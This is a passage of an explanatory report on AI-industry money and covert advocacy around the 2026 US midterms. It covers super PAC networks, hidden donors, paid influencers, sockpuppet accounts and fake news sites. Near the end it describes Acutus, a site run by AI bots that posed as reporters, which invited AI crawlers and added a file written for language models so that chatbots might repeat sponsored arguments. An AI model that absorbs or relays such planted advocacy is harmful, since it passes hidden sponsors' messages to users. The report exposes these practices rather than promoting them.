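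Leading the Future discloses its donors but not its contractors, roughly the reverse of the National Smokers Alliance. Hiding contractors is less serious than hiding donors, but it still matters because a super PAC and a candidate can coordinate illegally through a shared consultant.

### Public First

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger AI safeguards. Its central organisation, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Its co-founders are Brad Carson and Chris Stewart. Public First Action says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

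The best-known donor is Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million to Public First Action and wrote that the group opposes federal preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Both networks could therefore accept a national law, but they disagree about how strict it must be before it displaces state laws.

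The February statement did not mention any limit on how Public First Action could use the money, and Bloomberg Government's headline described the gift as a pledge to candidates. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

The restriction keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads, but that money can still help the campaigns indirectly. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First Action can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

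Most of those other donors are unknown. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million raised by June, so at least $60 million came from other people or organisations. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X are among them, but the group does not publish a list. According to Koltai, Public First Action passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Their reports name only Public First Action as the source of that money. A forum post from the spring, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, pointed out that nobody outside the group could tell who was funding its election work.

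*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Amodei and five Anthropic employees together gave it more than $2.2 million, according to Bloomberg figures in InternetUA's *Анthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026).

### Ads that leave out AI

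Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms and found that the AI-funded ads often did not mention AI.

Each network also tailored its ads to the audience, with some friendly to Trump and others hostile. Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Gober in Texas for being MAGA. Public First's super PACs did the same within Texas, where Defending Our Values ran an ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred.

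An ordinary explanation for leaving AI out of the ads is that super PACs talk about whatever moves voters. Polls in 2026 showed distrust of AI in both parties, so an ad that praised a candidate for being good to AI companies would probably have backfired. But Public First also left AI out of its ads for De La Cruz and Allred, even though its position on AI was the more popular one. In both cases, voters saw a message about Trump from a group that had chosen the candidate because of AI policy.

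### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district and finished second to Micah Lasher.

Reported spending on the race ranges from $21.3 million to more than $29 million. The lower figure comes from The Intercept's analysis of what the two networks spent for or against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's support at about $15 million, for a total of roughly $23 million. Late reports or rounding could account for the $2 million difference between these totals. The higher figure, which InternetUA repeats from Bloomberg, covers both sides and probably includes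 groups outside the two networks, since another tech billionaire had joined in by May.

By any of these counts, Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which suggests that money alone does not explain the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores, a prominent opponent, out of Congress without getting an opponent of regulation elected in his place. Bores told The Intercept that all the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

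Defeating Bores may have mattered to the super PACs mainly as a message to other candidates. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) pointed out that one new member of Congress would have had little power over AI law.

### The general election

Both networks cut back after the primaries. By late October they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, compared with $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Sledge calculated that contested general election races had received 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

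Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, "mostly on safe seats" according to Stan's summary of WIRED's reporting. "Mostly" presumably refers to the number of races, since nearly half of the money went to South Carolina.

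Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The losses therefore included Republicans backed by Public First. Voters' views on AI policy can't explain all of these losses, because Republicans were losing anyway that year.

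In a widely quoted tally, Molly White, who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, counted $250 million from the crypto and AI industries. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that $74.7 million was spent on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. AI super PACs accounted for only about $79 million of the cycle's total, so most of the money was crypto's, and the tally can't show how AI money did by itself.

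Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The crypto and AI super PACs maintained that they had not lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counters that they went undefeated only in races their candidates were always going to win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, even though his colleague Brockman was one of its largest sources. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

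### Lost races and influence in Congress

Super PACs can gain influence in Congress by backing candidates in safe seats as well as in close races. Candidates in safe seats will almost certainly take office, and may remember who helped them. Sledge suggested before the election that the aim might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", because a few members can sometimes block a bill, even though they are too few to pass one.

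The threat of spending may also have kept some politicians from proposing AI rules. That effect would be almost impossible to detect, since a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. In some general election races, however, Sledge observed that candidates publicly competed to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety.

By the summer of 2026, Leading the Future's spending had achieved little on preemption, the clearest test of its influence. In July, a year after the Senate removed the moratorium, the industry was still asking Congress for a single national framework. Meanwhile, several states had passed laws requiring more transparency from AI developers. The midterms could not settle the matter immediately because members elected in November do not take office until January 2027.

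### Four questions for both networks

Leading the Future discloses more about its election funding than Public First does. Federal filings name Leading the Future's largest donors. Public First, a network that campaigns for transparency from AI companies, gets most of the money in its super PACs from a nonprofit that keeps its donors private. Anthropic announced its gifts voluntarily but says they did not pay for the campaigning.

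The clearest difference from the National Smokers Alliance is that neither network claims a mass membership, so there are no supporters who might be insincere or paid. The super PACs buy advertising and speak to voters directly.

Vlasto and Moffatt run Leading the Future, and Carson and Stewart lead Public First Action. How much the donors decide is unknown, because nobody has published internal files from either network. Donors who give tens of millions of dollars to a group with a stated policy aim hardly need to issue instructions, and they can also stop giving.

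Both networks state their cause on their websites and in their announcements but often leave it out of their ads, and names such as American Mission and Jobs and Democracy don't reveal it. R.J. Reynolds similarly hid its cause with Get Government Off Our Back, but it also hid its funding. A voter who looks up American Mission can find Andreessen listed as a donor within minutes, while a search for Jobs and Democracy's donors turns up mainly Public First Action.

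The tobacco companies mostly had the same political aims, and competitors jointly funded the National Smokers Alliance. OpenAI's president and Anthropic, by contrast, have funded opposing networks, and each side has the means and motive to expose the other. Anthropic says the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. That makes its position more credible than a call for weaker rules, although a developer can still gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

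Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives the split much less weight. It counts both camps as one industry that has put more than $180 million into super PACs and nonprofits, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else. The data centre votes partly support this argument. On midterm election night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while the two best-funded AI networks were arguing over how to regulate an industry that their donors intended to keep building.

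## AI advocacy by nonprofits, paid influencers and fake accounts

Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliate of Leading the Future, can keep its donors private. Shortly before the launch, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would run issue ads supporting federal rather than state regulation. The group had about $50 million in cash by the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

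Most of that money probably came from donors the public can't identify. The super PAC Leading the Future has to report what it gives the nonprofit, Build American AI, and federal filings showed $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. It may have given more in 2026, but by the autumn it had paid out only about $12 million beyond its transfers to American Mission and Think Big, so it could have given Build American AI no more than that. If the nonprofit's own statement of its cash is right, at least $38 million came from somewhere else.

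Some of the money was for defending data centres. In August the group announced a campaign of ads, "grassroots engagement" and public education, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Sludge (2026) reports that construction had become a contentious issue in the midterms. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one of the group's posts, which begins, "Data centers are not evil." Unlike the super PAC ads about Trump, this message makes clear what the group wants, but voters still can't find out who paid for it.

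### Who has a say

In May 2026, Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, texted a reporter about its funding. "For this project I'm funded by four separate entities," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was one of them. He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal with Moffatt and Vlasto at Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages along with denials from Leading the Future and OpenAI. Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

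These statements conflict less than they seem to if Leamer used "OpenAI" to mean its president. The Brockmans could have helped fund the nonprofit through their gifts to Leading the Future, without donating to it directly. That reading doesn't explain the remark that corporate funders have a say. Leamer was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to invent the claim, but a text message is weak evidence of corporate control.

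Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among those who advised on setting up Leading the Future and Build American AI, but he says he is no longer involved. In 2026, however, both groups moved closer to OpenAI's positions. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, soon after OpenAI did. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after its campaign against Bores. A different group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. OpenAI may have influenced the change, but SB 315 had already passed by the time Build American AI endorsed it, and lobbyists often accept laws they have failed to stop.

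In Washington, the distinction between OpenAI and its president may not matter much. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

### Half a million supporters

Build American AI says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" advocates, and Leading the Future's leaders later said the number was close to a million. Transformer found in Google and Meta's advertising data that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads asking people for their contact details. If the ads produced the first half-million names, each name cost a little over a dollar.

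The ads had 10 to 12 million views by early March, so roughly one view in 20 or more would have had to produce a sign-up, a very high rate for online advertising. Some of the names may have come from elsewhere.

Most of the people on the list are probably real, but it is less clear what they agreed to. In some ads, the group asked them to help America "beat China", and in one it told them that "Congress must act now", a message that could easily appeal to someone who wants AI companies regulated. But in its template letter, the group asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The National Smokers Alliance, by contrast, recruited people who knew they were joining a group for smokers.

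Even a list of lukewarm supporters can be useful, though Brad Carson of the rival Public First Action called this one "vaporware". The crypto exchange Coinbase created a similar nonprofit, Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates, set up local chapters and brought supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Few of its members became effective organisers, but they allowed the industry to talk about "the crypto voter" instead of a handful of wealthy executives, and journalists who doubted that such voters existed had to mention the group's numbers.

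### Influencers

In spring 2026, a campaign for Build American AI offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to warn followers about Chinese AI. Lorenz, who specialises in reporting on paid political influence online, described the offer in WIRED in May. According to excerpts in Obsolete, marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staffer at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a risk to Americans.

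The sponsor is well established because the agency's staff named it. According to Transformer, the agency also said it reported directly to Vlasto, which suggests that a leader of the super PAC was supervising the nonprofit's campaign. Unless the creator labelled the video as an ad, a viewer would have taken the warning for the creator's own opinion.

In November, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell in Model Republic, revealed a larger set of campaigns. Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had shared links to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The shortened links sent readers through a tracking site that recorded the creator and the campaign before the article opened. Dowdell used these redirects to find more than 8,000 posts, most of them on subjects other than AI, and at least two dozen AI campaigns.

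The evidence points to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks or other actions. Many of the links lead to pages with a tag that identifies the firm as the source of the visit. Links on a web domain that WIRED connected to the firm in 2022 passed through the same tracking site as these links. An archived copy of the firm's software contains its payment terms for creators. Urban Legend declined to comment.

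Urban Legend's clients are hard to identify. One post carried an ad disclosure and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to the Trump adviser David Sacks, and several served the interests of the chipmaker Nvidia. Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. Somebody evidently coordinated the article and its promotion, but the Trump administration was defending the same sales, so the article's subject doesn't show that Nvidia paid.

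After right-wing influencers posted identical attacks on new AI rules, Model Republic suggested that the PR firm Influenceable was responsible, because several of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to the firm's earlier campaigns. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* calls this a reasonable guess. The identical wording is good evidence that someone supplied the text, but the earlier ties are weak evidence that Influenceable did, since influencers can work for several firms.

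### Model Republic's own interest

Much of the evidence on covert AI advocacy comes from Model Republic, a site that belongs to the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit and persistent critic of OpenAI. The Midas Project's executive director, Tyler Johnston, says that an anonymous account linked to the same political network has targeted him. One reader complained beneath an article that the site should disclose its authors and their funding. The later articles on Nvidia carry bylines.

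Leamer made a similar objection to Transformer, pointing to its funders on the AI safety side in a reply reported in Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Readers should know about such funding, just as they should know who funds Build American AI. But the funding has little bearing on whether a link passes through a tracking site, which anyone can check. It matters more when a writer has to guess who the sponsor is, and Model Republic sometimes overstates its evidence in its headlines.

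### Fake critics

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and "John Doomer" posed as one of those people. According to Obsolete, "John Doomer" posted an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted in other posts of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage data centre cooling.

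The rifle post appeared two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed the attack on the inflammatory language of "doomers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but at least some of that language came from an account that only pretended to be a doomer.

In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several of the sockpuppet accounts, Transformer reports. Days earlier, OpenAI had published standards for AI advocacy in which it told groups not to use astroturfing. The admission makes this the best-established case of sockpuppeting in AI politics, though it leaves open whether anyone at Build American AI ordered or approved the posts.

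The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes further and says that the super PAC funded the accounts to push calls for violence. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, bases this partly on who shared the posts, naming Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Sharing the posts shows that they had seen them and perhaps enjoyed them, but they may not have known who wrote them.

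Tobacco companies mostly invented supporters, whereas John Doomer posed as an AI critic to make AI's critics look dangerous. Anyone who repeated the posts as evidence against the AI safety movement was therefore spreading a fabrication. The nearest tobacco parallel is the misleadingly named Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen offered only a written interview and had already chosen a loaded headline. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no such journalist. Johnston explains how the site worked in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

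Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines and no named editors. An AI detector classified only three of them as human work. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's public code was stronger evidence of AI use. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that "the AI interviewer" should ask. The site's records also showed little human checking. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the site published all 42. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave Acutus an interview, apparently without knowing that the interviewer was software.

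Johnston traced the site to Leading the Future through circumstantial evidence. Only four posts on X had ever linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, a Republican publicist, had written or shared two of them. Hynes's company, Novus Public Affairs, listed Moffatt's consulting firm, Targeted Victory, as a client. The super PAC then provided stronger evidence when it said that a "third-party vendor" had used the platform "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship.

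That statement confirms that a contractor for Leading the Future used Acutus. It doesn't support Johnston's claim that OpenAI "now appears to be funding" the site, for which he offers no direct evidence. Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. Others favoured drug manufacturers, crypto companies and Republican Senate candidates, so the site looks more like a publicist's service for many clients than an AI industry project. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* brought the story to a wider audience, but the super PAC's statement is stronger evidence.

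Few people seem to have read Acutus, but its articles may also have been intended for AI systems. The site's operators invited AI companies' crawlers to collect the articles and added a file written for language models. If a chatbot repeated an article's argument, its user would find it even harder to trace the argument to the sponsor than a reader of the site would.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

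More than 400 fake accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit have sided with Nvidia since November 2025, mainly by opposing US controls on AI chip exports to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* reports that they posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and other ordinary people. X listed about 80% of them as American but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong. After the *Financial Times* published damaging allegations about Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts defended him in almost the same words.

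Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports export controls. Others insulted members of Congress from both parties. The replies would have misled a congressional office that used them to judge public opinion, much as the tobacco letters misled OSHA, though real smokers wrote many of those letters.

Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The same accounts also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war, so the operators apparently worked for several clients. Someone therefore probably paid for the posts about chips, but this doesn't prove that Nvidia did. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find their source. Chinese buyers and Nvidia's shareholders, among others,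 also stood to gain from looser export rules.

### Coalitions and borrowed nonprofits

A company can also speak through a coalition without deceiving anyone. The American Infrastructure Alliance names OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank among its backers, so an official it contacts knows whose investments are at stake. In spring 2026, however, critics accused OpenAI of astroturfing a children's safety coalition to lend credibility to its policies. Johnston mentions the accusation but doesn't give the evidence for it.

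An older case involves some of the same people as Build American AI. Leamer used to be a vice president at Targeted Victory, and Build American AI's president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there. Leamer also runs the Digital First Project, part of the nonprofit American Resolve, whose head is a partner at Targeted Victory. In 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory to turn the public against its competitor TikTok. Transformer reports that the Digital First Project ran ads against TikTok in early 2023. The timing and the shared staff are good reason to ask whether Meta paid for the ads, but they do not prove that it did.

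### Money behind AI's critics

Industry figures make the same charge against their opponents. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, claimed a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the public's distrust of AI.

The Philadelphia Inquirer identifies the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn as the most influential of the large donors to the AI safety movement. Both were early investors in Anthropic, so they also have a commercial interest, but the public knows who they are. Public First Action is a harder case because it has not disclosed most of its donors. It presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

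Someone also appears to have paid influencers to spread warnings about AI. Three of the articles that Dowdell found in the Urban Legend campaigns took a cautious or pro-safety line. Influencers who don't disclose payment for such posts mislead their followers as much as those who don't disclose payment from Build American AI. More of the articles favored the industry, which shows that its side used this firm more, though safety donors may have used others.

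Other suspicions are easier to dismiss. In 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got more than 100 million views within a day, and some people suspected a coordinated campaign. Obsolete replies that if astroturfing could achieve that, the AI industry would have a better image. That argument isn't decisive, since a campaign can amplify a sincere message, but Coxon was a real employee who risked a career to give the warning under a real name.

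### Is the anger about data centres manufactured?

Some of the online opposition to data centres is fake. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) covers one of these groups, whose users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts criticising American data centres. They then posed as Americans from various backgrounds on several social networks.

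In August, X said it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy, or about one in a thousand of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had identified. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) greatly overstates what these numbers show. X called the debate "legitimate" and said only that the accounts "could manipulate" it.

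OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign. That is a reason to seek outside confirmation of its finding, but not to dismiss it, because the company can read user prompts that outsiders can't see. X's announcement makes the general claim of Chinese activity more credible, but it doesn't show that the two companies found the same operation.

Opposition to data centres is too broad for a few hundred accounts to explain. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by MPR News (2026), 77% of Americans were worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose one in their own community. Candidates of both parties responded, and the number of campaign ads mentioning data centres rose from a handful in January to about 164 in August. The Tech Oversight Project reports that 86% of voters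 in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres there. Votes are better evidence of local opinion than social media posts because foreign operators using false names can't cast them.
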